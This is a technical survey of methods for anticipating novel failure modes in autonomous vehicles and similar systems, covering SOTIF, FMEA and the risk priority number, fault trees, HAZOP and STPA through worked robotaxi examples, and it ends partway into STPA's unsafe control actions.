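# Anticipating novel failure modes of autonomous systems before deployment: methods and their limits

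## Hazards, failure modes and what makes a failure novel

In hazard analysis, the designers of a machine try to work out, before anyone relies on it, how it could injure people or do other damage. Designers of aircraft, chemical plants and cars have done this for decades. Autonomous systems (vehicles, robots, aircraft and software agents that act without a person directing each move) have made it harder. They have also increased an old worry that an analysis covers only the failures somebody thought of. A *novel failure mode* is a way of failing that was missing from the designers' analysis when they released the system.

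### The basic terms

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a zebra crossing with the sun low and straight ahead. A woman steps off the kerb, but glare has washed out the camera image, so the software doesn't detect her and the taxi doesn't slow down.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible want to prevent, in this case her injury or death. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to the loss under some conditions of its surroundings. The hazard here was a taxi moving at speed with no usable view of the road ahead. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because the same hazard would have harmed nobody if the crossing had been empty. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a component or a whole system does something other than what the situation requires. Here, the camera software reports a clear crossing when a person is on it. A leaking brake line is another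 failure mode, and could lead to the same injury through a different hazard.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the company designed the taxi, say dry city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h, and it includes the winter afternoon. Engineers who think of glare in time may add a radar and make the taxi slow down when the image degrades. The *residual risk* is the risk from glare that remains, since radars miss people too, plus the risk from everything the engineers never considered.

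Standards bodies differ in what they count as harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares three standards, including ISO 26262 and UL 4600. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions of the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and counts only injury to people as harm. UL 4600, which is specific to autonomous vehicles, uses the broader term "losses", which includes damage to property and the environment. The definition used determines which events are listed as hazards. A robotaxi that stops in its lane to avoid a crash may injure no one but still delay a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, a count the fire department later raised to 74.

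Judging how bad a hazard is also requires knowing the setting. Hawkins's University of York guidance, *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, uses *hazardous event* for a hazard combined with a particular operational situation. However, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds two possible readings of the term in ISO 21448, the standard most relevant to the taxi.

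The taxi's camera, computer and brakes all worked as their makers specified. ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and covers faults that make the vehicle depart from it, so cases like this one needed a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF. In SOTIF terms, the taxi's weakness is a *functional insufficiency*, and the low sun is the *triggering condition* that activates it. An insufficiency can be a limit of the technology, such as a camera's tolerance for glare, or a gap in the specification. ISO (2022) illustrates a technological limit with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

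### What changes when nobody is driving

Ordinary cars often encounter unexpected situations, and the driver usually handles them. ISO's table of automation levels shows how that duty shifts. At Levels 0 to 2, the driver monitors the road and is the fallback when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, and a user must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system also serves as the fallback.

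ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to the relevant situation, and how controllable the result is. Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic for a vehicle with no one aboard to control it. Where an analyst could once write "the driver notices and brakes", the entry now needs a technical answer. A competent driver could handle many surprises that no one had written down, but without a driver the analyst has to supply an answer for each one separately.

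The other difficulty is the environment. The designer of an industrial press can more or less list its inputs, such as whether the guard is open and whether a workpiece is present. A vehicle on a public road has to build a picture of its surroundings from partial and noisy sensor data, and those surroundings may include things missing from its training data. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people dressed in yellow. The software may then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It may also treat yellow tape at an emergency scene as a harmless piece of plastic rather than a warning to keep out.

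Both difficulties arise at the edge of the operational design domain. In older safety practice, a claim of safety applied to a stated environment, and a person kept the machine inside it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A driverless car has to keep itself within its limits. It must respond to foreseeable events that arrive unexpectedly, such as a cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast. It must also respond to conditions that the design team did not recognise as limits, even though the engineers have no obvious signal to program it to look for.

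All of this means that safety depends more on the written analysis, although it does not show that autonomous vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers, who, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge, make every mistake that robotaxis make. Hawkins reports that the techniques suggested in ISO 26262, including brainstorming and checklists, have not proved particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because the situations are so numerous and varied.

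### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. A scenario is roughly a sequence of scenes over a period of time, together with what the road users do in them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe as the new part of the scheme.

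| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: low sun at a crossing, once engineers have seen the camera fail in it | Area 1: the same crossing under an even grey sky |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: a costume that defeats the pedestrian detector, before anyone has met one | Area 4: an odd carnival float that the taxi would handle well |

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers explicitly evaluate the risk in area 2 and reduce it by modifying the function. For area 3, they use verification and validation to bring the probability down to an acceptable level, and support that claim with statistical testing. Developers usually deal with an area 3 scenario in two steps. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, describes the first step,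 in which validation uncovers an unknown hazardous scenario and so makes it a known one. The scenario is still hazardous, so engineers then have to improve the function or restrict where the vehicle operates to reduce the risk.

People often describe the aim as shrinking area 3, which is a fair summary with one catch. As Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, the size of an area stands for the number of scenarios in it and not for their risk. Risk combines probability with severity, so in the simplest model the risk from area 3 is

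R = Σ pᵢ · sᵢ

where the sum runs over all unknown hazardous scenarios, pᵢ is how often scenario *i* leads to harm per kilometre and sᵢ is how severe that harm is. Take some invented numbers. Area 3 holds one scenario that causes harm once per million kilometres and 10,000 others that each do so once per billion kilometres, all equally severe. Over a billion kilometres the single scenario produces 1,000 harmful events and the rest produce 10,000. Finding and fixing the single one removes about 9% of the risk. Finding and fixing a hundred of the others removes less than 1%, although it shrinks the area a hundred times as much.

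A distribution like this, in which very many kinds of event are each rare but together make up a large share of the risk, has a *heavy tail*. Koopman and Widen's main objection to ISO 21448 is based on this property. The standard allows for improvement after release, but they read it as assuming that developers will already have found enough scenarios to leave no unreasonable risk on the first day. With a heavy tail, that may be impossible in practice. The habit of judging hazards one at a time adds to the problem, because each of the 10,000 rare scenarios above looks negligible at one event per billion kilometres, while together they produce one event per 100,000 kilometres. UL 4600 highly recommends adding the risks up, but the total will omit any scenarios that developers have not identified.

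Developers also cannot measure area 3 directly, so they have to infer its risk from what their searches and tests find. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 provides no method for determining the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk.

### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

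After an accident, a company may call the failure unforeseen. The word covers at least three situations, and they need different remedies.

In the simplest case, nobody listed the hazard. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it appropriately. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do imagine a collision with a pedestrian in a reflective costume of a kind the engineers had never come across. The remedy is a wider search, through analysts from more places or more varied test driving.

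Sometimes engineers list a hazard but wrongly judge it too rare, too mild or already under control. Madala and Do describe a team that knows pedestrians differ in race but assumes its detection model will find all of them. The model then misses people of a certain race. A longer list would not have helped this team, which needed to test its assumption. The four-area grid also has no place for a scenario that engineers have put in area 1 but that belongs in area 2.

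The remaining situation is a new combination of familiar elements. ISO formally defines a version of this, the *multiple-point functional insufficiency*, as a weakness in one element that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in others. In its example of a highway driving assistant, harm similarly requires a combination of an inattentive driver, a condition that defeats the camera monitoring the driver, and a condition that sends the car on a wrong trajectory. An analyst could easily list each of these conditions, but there are far more ways to combine them. If thirty features of a scene (weather, lighting, road surface and so on) can each take four values, there are 120 single values, 6,960 pairs and 259,840 triples. The number of complete scenes is 4³⁰, a little over 10¹⁸.

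Unlisted hazards and unlisted combinations count as novel failure modes. A misjudged hazard is not strictly novel, because the analysis included it, but it can injure people just as badly.

In real accidents it can be hard to say which situation applies. Koopman and Widen recount a case in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then lost track of her, and the robotaxi pulled over with her underneath. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen answer that it is highly problematic for a vehicle that has just struck someone to move without first establishing where that person is, however the person got there.

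Both descriptions fit the same accident. Hardly any analyst would list the exact sequence of events, but many could have written "the vehicle moves off after a collision without locating the victim". Whether a failure counts as foreseen therefore depends partly on how finely one describes it. An entry as coarse as "the car hits a person" covers nearly everything but gives a designer nothing to work on. A more useful test is whether the analysis included an entry specific enough for someone to have acted on it.

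### Unknown to whom

Madala and Do use set theory to make explicit that what counts as "unknown" depends on the agent, which may be a single analyst or a whole organisation. For any given agent, they divide universal knowledge U into the set K that the agent possesses and the set N that it does not, so that U = K ∪ N.

Applied to people, this gives a ladder. Suppose a test driver notes in a log that the taxi behaves oddly in low sun, and the safety analyst never reads the log. The failure is unknown to the analyst and known to the company. Suppose instead that nobody in the company has noticed, but a competitor has already described the same problem in a public recall. Then it is unknown to the company and known to the field. If the company's knowledge includes everything its analysts know, and the field's includes everything its companies know, the unknowns nest:

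N(field) ⊆ N(company) ⊆ N(analyst)

Most of what surprises an individual analyst need not surprise everybody, and better record-keeping or shared incident reports can address it fairly easily. Only the innermost set requires discovery. Madala and Do use the term *unknown known* for information that lies within an agent's knowledge but that the agent has not identified. The unread log is a fair example at the company level. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life, so a judgement of novelty also has to specify a date, normally the date of release.

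Madala and Do also treat the vehicle and the machine-learning models inside it as agents with unknowns of their own. What a car "knows" refers loosely to what its training data cover and what its software does with the sensor output. In one of their examples, the lidar, a laser ranging sensor, detects a pedestrian whom the camera software misses, and the vehicle ignores the detection because its software gives the cameras priority. In another, engineers never train a vehicle for snow because snow is improbable in its region. The engineers know about snow, but for that vehicle it is an *edge case*, a situation that the design or the training data cover poorly or not at all, whether or not it is rare in the world. Conversely, a vehicle may cope with a situation that no engineer thought of, because models generalise to some extent beyond their training data.

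### Where the methods came from

Most histories of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for working out how each component could fail and what would follow, begin with a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949. The evidence for that origin is thinner than its popularity suggests. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on an internet forum, Jimmy123 remarks that training courses repeat it and asks who has ever seen the document. The aerospace industry drove the development of formal procedures in the 1960s. A later military version, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), is easy to find, and it replaced a naval edition of 1974. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came from the chemical industry. Hawkins explains that analysts there applied a fixed set of guidewords to the flows of material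 through a plant to find ways they could deviate from the intended ones. Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the carmaker BYD, presents STPA as a response to methods that treat an accident as a chain of events. In systems full of software, an accident can come from a flaw in the software's design, a human decision, or an unsafe interaction between components that each work as specified, so analysts using STPA look for ways the control of the system could become unsafe even if no part breaks.

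## Analysis from components upwards: FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP all start from an existing design. Analysts need to know the system's parts and what each should do so that they can reason about departures from that. In FMEA, they work upwards from a failed part to its effect on the vehicle. With a fault tree, they work down from one bad outcome to the part failures that could produce it. In HAZOP, they start from a deviation from intended behaviour and look for both its causes and its consequences.

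### FMEA step by step

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) published a complete FMEA of a forward collision avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They based their description of the system on patents and technical literature. The system uses a radar, a camera and motion sensors to detect obstacles ahead of a car with a human driver. A collision controller estimates the probability of a crash and warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brakes automatically and cuts the engine's torque.

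The analyst first divides the system into subsystems and components. Here the subsystems are the collision controller, the brake controller and the engine torque controller, and the components include the warning indicator and the accelerator position sensor.

Next, the analyst states each component's function. The warning indicator has to display a warning. The brake system has two functions, switching from automatic to manual braking and switching back. All later steps depend on this one, because a failure mode is a departure from a stated function.

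The analyst then works out how each function could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For instance, a cracked solder joint cuts off the radar's output, so the object detection system receives no distance readings. One level up, the missing readings are the failure mode, and late braking is the effect.

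Engineers can wrongly predict a fault's effects even in systems they know well. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, identified 13 realistic faults in an e-bike system and simulated the effects of each. For 5 of the 13, the simulated effects did not match what the engineers had expected. This is a small sample from one product, but a wrongly predicted effect leads to a wrong severity score, so engineers list the hazard but misjudge how serious it is.

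The fourth step is scoring. Sulaman and colleagues rate severity from 1 (no impact) to 5 (catastrophic) and occurrence from 1 (a probability of 0.01%) to 5 (50%). They also score how likely the current reviews and tests are to catch the cause. They left the last step, choosing measures, out of their study, although their worksheet already names tests for every row, such as functional tests, code reviews and, against intruders, a security test using known attack patterns.

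Their worksheet has 21 rows, of which these are five:

| Row | Component and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision probability estimator: calculate the probability of a collision | Wrong estimate | Software defect | Risk of hitting the vehicle in front | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| 9 | Brake system: switch from automatic to manual braking | Manual brake does not activate | Software defect in handling events or queues | Improper braking, possible crash | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
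| 3 | Warning indicator: alert the driver | Warning display fails | Software defect | Driver not alerted to danger | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | Object detection by radar or camera | Radar and camera in error | Software defect or failed device | Driver not alerted to danger | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 21 | Protection of the system's assets | Attacker poses as a measurement device | Encryption problem or security breach | System unreliable, potentially unsafe | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

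### The risk priority number

The last column holds the *risk priority number*, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Teams traditionally work down from the highest numbers until time or money runs out. In this worksheet the spoofed sensor has the highest possible severity score but ranks last of 21 rows, below a failed warning display. Sulaman and colleagues themselves call the number misleading in this case. The ranking would be defensible if such attacks were as rare as the score implies, but attacks don't occur at a steady rate as failures from worn bearings do. Their probability can jump on the day someone publishes the method.

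The arithmetic is also flawed. On five-point scales the RPN ranges from 1 to 125, but it can take only 30 values, with none between 100 and 125. Different judgements can also produce the same RPN. Five rows of the worksheet score 24, three as 4 × 3 × 2, one as 4 × 2 × 3 and one as 3 × 2 × 4.

A deeper objection is that the scores are ordinal. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. If the team had labelled its severity grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the order of the grades and the judgements behind them would be the same, but the spoofed sensor would score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30 and rank above the failed display at 18. The occurrence scale causes a similar distortion, because its top grade represents a probability 5,000 times that of its bottom grade but makes the RPN only five times as large.

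The detection scoring also conflicts with the paper's definition of the scale. Sulaman and colleagues define 1 as a very low probability (0 to 19%) that current controls will catch the cause, and 5 as a very high one (80 to 100%). Under that definition, better testing would raise the RPN, which makes no sense. But they give row 9 a 4, describe it as low, and explain that reviews and tests would catch the defect with a probability of only 20 to 39%. They evidently reversed the scale when scoring, with 5 for the failures that are hardest to catch, and the printed definition is presumably a mistake.

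This confusion can reverse the ranking of failures. An analyst who made the same judgements but followed the printed definition would score row 1 at 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 instead of 80, and the failed display at 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 instead of 18. The same confusion appears in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), which describes low detection scores as a low chance of detection in one passage, but elsewhere treats a 2 as excellent detection and a 10 as very poor.

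The car industry has since moved away from the RPN. In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American body, and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) merged their manuals into what AIAG (2019) called the first international guide to FMEA. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), a summary, sets out seven steps. The main additions to the procedure above are planning and documentation. In the risk analysis step, an *action priority* replaces the RPN.

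Analysts still score severity, occurrence and detection, now from 1 to 10, but they look up the combination in a table that gives an action priority of high, medium or low. The table puts most weight on severity and least on detection. Barsalou compares two failures, one scored 10, 6, 2 and the other 2, 6, 10, which both have an RPN of 120. The first threatens life and gets a high priority, while the second would barely be noticed by customers and gets a low one. When the priority is high, the team must improve the design or justify in writing why it won't. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced action priority, though Barsalou notes that it lets teams keep the RPN.

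This fixes the problem with multiplying the scores, but the result still depends on the occurrence score. A failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1 gets a low priority however hard it is to detect. A team that has never seen a failure and can't quite imagine it would naturally give it an occurrence score of 1. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on high and medium priorities would require as many actions as acting on every RPN of 100 or more. The workload falls only if the team acts on high priorities alone.

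### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst picks one unwanted event and keeps asking how it could happen. Take a driverless taxi that does not brake for a pedestrian:

```
Taxi does not brake for a pedestrian
└─ OR
   ├─ Perception reports nobody
   │    └─ AND: camera misses the person, radar misses the person
   └─ Brakes do not respond
        └─ AND: main circuit fails, backup circuit fails
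```

An OR gate means that any one of its inputs is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. The analyst can use the tree to find the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event, called *minimal cut sets*. In this tree, they are camera plus radar, and main circuit plus backup circuit. A set with a single member would be a single point of failure, and this tree has none.

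The tree can also be used to calculate probabilities. If two inputs are independent and have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives pq and an OR gate gives p + q − pq. For example, if the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 (an invented figure) and the misses are treated as independent, the calculated chance that both miss is one in a million.

That result assumes that the two sensors miss people independently. Suppose heavy rain falls during 1% of encounters, each sensor then misses one person in 20, and these cases make up half of its misses. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still one in 1,000, but in the rain both miss the same person once in 400 encounters, which adds 25 joint misses per million encounters overall. An analyst can add rain to the tree as a common cause, but one who doesn't think of it will get a figure about 25 times too low, and nothing in the tree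 will reveal the error.

Software agents have the same problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual reliabilities gave an invalid result. Adding a second copy of an agent as a checker therefore helps less than an AND-gate calculation would indicate.

A more important limit of fault trees for novel failures is that they require predefined hazards, as *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. An analyst may well discover an unexpected route to a known accident, but someone has to name the accident before the analyst can draw the tree.

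### HAZOP and its guide words

A HAZOP team, usually five or six analysts and a leader, takes one function at a time and combines it with each word on a fixed list. For each combination the team asks whether the deviation could arise, why, and what would follow. Hawkins describes a version for automated driving with separate lists for perception, planning and action. Its words for perception are *no*, *non-existent*, *erroneous*, *too large* and *too small*. Applied to the function "measure the distance to the vehicle ahead", three of them might give these entries:

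| Guide word | Deviation | Scene | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Software reports no distance | End of a motorway queue | Taxi keeps its speed and hits the last car |
| Too large | Software reports 60 m when the gap is 30 m | Wet road, car ahead braking | Taxi brakes too late |
| Too small | Software reports 10 m when the gap is 50 m | Lorry close behind | Taxi brakes hard for no reason and the lorry hits it |

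None of these failures requires a broken part. Road spray could cause the second, and a reflection could cause the third. The scene column matters because the same distance error would be harmless on an empty road.

The lists grow quickly. Hawkins reports a HAZOP of a lane-centring system that applied seven guide words to 24 component functions, giving 168 combinations, and the analysts ended up with 113 hazardous malfunctions. The guide words were loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested and locked function. None of these would prompt a team to consider a correct steering command that arrives half a second late.

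Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. They used SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for computer-based systems, whose guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. They adapted the definitions to robots, so that "commission" includes an arm starting to move without a valid trigger. Many of the hazards they identified came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people or software misreading the state of the system, rather than from failed components. They also used STPA, so these findings can't be attributed to the guide words alone.

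Guide words help a team systematically consider deviations it would otherwise skip, but someone still has to imagine the situations in which a deviation would hurt someone. Stefanakos and colleagues say that SHARD depends on analysts' ability to think creatively, and that its findings lose much of their value if the finished system differs significantly from the design on paper.

### Where the part-by-part approach breaks

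Hawkins includes FMEA among the ISO 26262 techniques he rates poorly for autonomous driving, and says practitioners most commonly adopt HAZOP and STPA instead. He gives no measurements, but his reason is that driving situations vary, which is consistent with the worksheet above having no column for the situation. Sulaman and colleagues could score a brake failure as catastrophic without saying where the car was, because a failed brake is dangerous almost anywhere. The danger of a perception error depends more on the situation, since the same error may be fatal at a crossing and irrelevant ten metres further on.

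FMEA also takes failures one at a time, a restriction that both Sulaman and colleagues and Barsalou acknowledge. The 21 rows give 210 pairs and 1,330 triples, none of which are scored. One such pair is row 3, in which the warning display fails, and row 10, in which automatic braking fails to activate. The automatic brake may still save a driver who gets no warning, and a driver may still react to the warning if the automatic brake fails, but neither protection remains when both fail. An AND gate in a fault tree represents this pair easily, so analysts often use the two methods together. However, the fault tree only helps with combinations of failures that the analyst has already listed.

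Harm can also occur when no part has failed. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI-based systems because engineers developed them for random hardware failures. A relay wears out at a rate its maker can measure, whereas software contains design errors, such as two processes accessing the same variable in the wrong order, that cause a failure every time the same conditions recur until someone changes the design. An engineer can learn little about such an error from a mean time between failures.

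Khlaaf's argument is strongest against FMEA's numerical scores. It is less convincing as a claim that analysts can't use FMEA for software at all, since 17 of the 21 rows in the collision avoidance worksheet name a software defect as a cause. But those rows contain little information. A programmer can't tell from "software defect" where to look, and the 10% likelihood behind row 9's occurrence score is a guess about whether a design error exists, not a frequency. She also makes the more practical point that engineers meant FMEA to be part of a broader analysis of the whole system. Used that way, it works as intended on a robotaxi's wiring, power supply and brake hydraulics.

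*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, works through a case that involves no fault. A driving feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. Perception software classifies roads as suitable or unsuitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature switches on where the driver still needs to steer.

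Under ISO 26262, this event received no safety integrity rating, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a malfunction, the same event was assessed as a possible severe injury that drivers could normally, but not always, avert. It was traced to a possible flaw in what the software had learned. The case is an illustration and simply assumes that the remaining risk would be unacceptable, but it shows how a team could exclude a component from detailed analysis because of a rating that covers only malfunctions.

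### Learned components and end-to-end models

The second step of FMEA is hard to apply to a neural network. Engineers can say what a pedestrian detector is for, but they have no specification that gives the correct output for every possible image, so they train it on labelled examples instead. Its internal parts are also hard to analyse, because no engineer assigned a function to any particular layer or weight.

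The analyst has to treat the whole network as one component with a few obvious failure modes: it misses an object, reports one that isn't there, puts an object in the wrong class or place, or responds too late. Row 5 of the worksheet, for example, gives all of object detection a single line and an RPN of 18, tied for second lowest of the 21. Glare, a worker in yellow and a pedestrian in a reflective costume would all fall under that line, but nothing in it would alert an engineer to any of them.

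Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of software with machine learning rarely use FMEA or STPA. They attribute this to the labour involved and the need for experienced safety engineers. Since 2025, researchers who have tried to adapt the component-based methods have mostly looked for something other than components to list in the first column of the worksheet.

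One option is to apply FMEA to the network's outputs. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, treat each way of misreading a traffic sign as a failure mode. Reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 is severe, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is much less so, because both signs tell the driver to take care. They calculate the risk of each misreading by multiplying its probability by its severity, and omit FMEA's usual detection score because the system works on live images. They then combine three networks by a vote that gives more weight to those with less risky errors. In their experiments, the vote improved accuracy, reduced severe misreadings and was more robust than single networks to deliberately altered images.

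This works because a sign classifier has a closed list of answers. The German benchmark has 43 kinds of sign, so there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions, and a computer can score them all. The possible causes of those confusions remain open-ended. The probabilities come from a set of test images, so they hold on the road only as far as conditions there resemble those images.

An FMEA can also list the steps of development. Manufacturers have long used *process FMEA*, in which each row is a step in making the product. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites *Introducing the ML FMEA*, a 2025 paper that applies this method to the development of machine learning for safety-critical uses. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* takes a similar approach to training data. It lists failure modes such as labelling errors and missing scenarios, and includes process checks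 on collection, annotation and validation. This seems the most natural of the adaptations, because a labelling procedure, unlike a trained network, has a specified function from which people can deviate. An engineer can act on a failure mode such as "annotators skip people who are partly hidden". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* also warns that such an analysis can become exhaustive and resource-intensive and may miss interactions between failures. Even a flawless process will not reveal a scenario that nobody thought to collect.

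*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) begins instead with general weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation, slow response and the difficulty of explaining their outputs. In one entry, in essence, the network fails to detect objects in unseen conditions and the car crashes. The corresponding safety goal is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. Listing unseen conditions as a separate entry may prompt the team to add uncertainty estimates or retraining, but the entry's description of the hazard is hardly more specific than "the car hits a person".

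Researchers have extended fault trees in a similar way. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the tree for a braking system's proximity alert includes the learned detector as a basic event with its own failure probability. The event represents insufficient performance rather than a random hardware failure. The tree leaves out errors in conventional software, following recommended practice in that field. Treating the two differently is reasonable up to a point, because engineers can estimate a detector's error rate from tests. This approach gives them a target for the detector as a whole but doesn't identify which objects the detector will miss.

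End-to-end driving models, which learn to turn sensor data into driving commands, are hard to divide into parts. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) rate fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP "weak" for analysing learned systems and their own extension of STPA "strong". These ratings deserve some caution because they are the researchers' own judgement. They propose dividing the model back into parts (perception, navigation, and prediction and planning) and its development into five stages, from designing the scenes to deployment. In a highway driving case, this led them to hazards such as an incomplete set of training scenes, which an analysis of the finished car alone would probably have missed.

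They confine the method to *modular* end-to-end models, whose developers train the modules together but keep explicit interfaces between them. A *monolithic* model is a single network from sensors to controls, with no such interfaces. An analyst therefore can't list the failure modes of its perception separately from those of its planning, and can analyse only the model as a whole and the process that produced it.

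## Analysis from control downwards: STPA

Even a monolithic driving model issues commands, and an analyst can ask when each command would be dangerous. STPA is a systematic way to do this for people and organisations as well as software. The analyst starts from the losses and works down to the reasons why any of them might give a dangerous command.

### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson's premise is that accidents come from inadequate control of a system. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this in their STPA handbook with the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. But the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software's requirements omitted this expected behaviour. According to the handbook, the software shut the engines down while the spacecraft was still 40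 metres above the ground.

A less serious example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked as its makers intended, so the ferries' motion triggered it, and nobody could drive the cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA describes such cases with a feedback loop. A *controller* sends commands, called *control actions*, to the process it controls, and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its commands using a *process model*, its current representation of the process and its surroundings. The lander's process model indicated that the craft was on the ground while it was still falling.

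Leveson and Thomas define control broadly enough to include backup parts, maintenance, regulation, insurance and workplace culture. It's hard to think of an accident that would not count as a result of inadequate control. Even an accident caused by a worn relay counts, because someone could have specified a backup. The premise that accidents result from inadequate control is therefore almost impossible to refute, and it makes more sense as advice about where to look for hazards. Its value depends on whether analysts who follow it find hazards they would otherwise miss.

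### Step one: losses and hazards

Suppose the traffic lights at a city intersection have failed and a police officer is directing traffic by hand. A driverless taxi approaches. The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent:

- L-1: People are killed or injured.
- L-2: Vehicles or other property are damaged.
- L-3: Emergency services are delayed.

The analyst then names the states of the taxi that could lead to them, and notes the connection in brackets:

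- H-1: The taxi comes too close to another road user. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: The taxi enters an intersection when other traffic has priority. [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-3: The taxi blocks a road that other vehicles need. [L-3]

"The camera loses sight of the officer" is a possible cause of H-2, so it does not belong on this list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes or components this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. They recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage.

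The analyst restates a hazard as a *safety constraint*, a condition the system must meet to prevent it. For H-2, the constraint is that the taxi must not enter an intersection when other traffic has priority. The analyst can add another constraint in case prevention fails, which is that if the taxi does enter, it must detect the crossing traffic and avoid a collision.

### Step two: the control structure

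Next, the analyst draws who controls what. Commands go down the diagram and feedback comes up:

```
Police officer
   ↓ stop, wait, go             ↑ what the officer can see of the taxi
Driving software
   ↓ brake, hold, move, steer   ↑ speed, position, camera, radar, lidar
Brakes, motor and steering
```

The officer belongs at the top because the officer has authority over the taxi. Leveson and Thomas stress that including a command in the diagram does not mean that anyone will obey it. They place air traffic control above pilots because it has authority over them, although pilots may disregard an instruction when safety requires it.

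The analyst then gives each controller its responsibilities and works out what it needs to know to meet them. For the driving software, part of the result might be:

| Responsibility | What the process model must contain | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when an officer orders it | An officer has stopped this lane | Camera images of the officer's gestures |
| Stay stopped until the officer releases the lane | The order still applies | Camera images of a release signal |
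| Cross only when the way is clear | Positions and speeds of crossing vehicles | Cameras, radar and lidar |

The second row points to a difficulty. An officer may raise a hand for two seconds and expect the taxi to wait for a minute. The cameras can detect the gesture, but the software has to retain its meaning for the rest of that minute.

The officer also has a process model. A human driver can nod or make eye contact, which helps to confirm that the driver has understood the message. If the driver's seat is empty, the officer knows only that the taxi has stopped, and may reasonably assume that it will stay there.

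### Step three: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA provides four ways for this to happen. Here they are for the command "hold", which keeps the taxi stationary at the stop line:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
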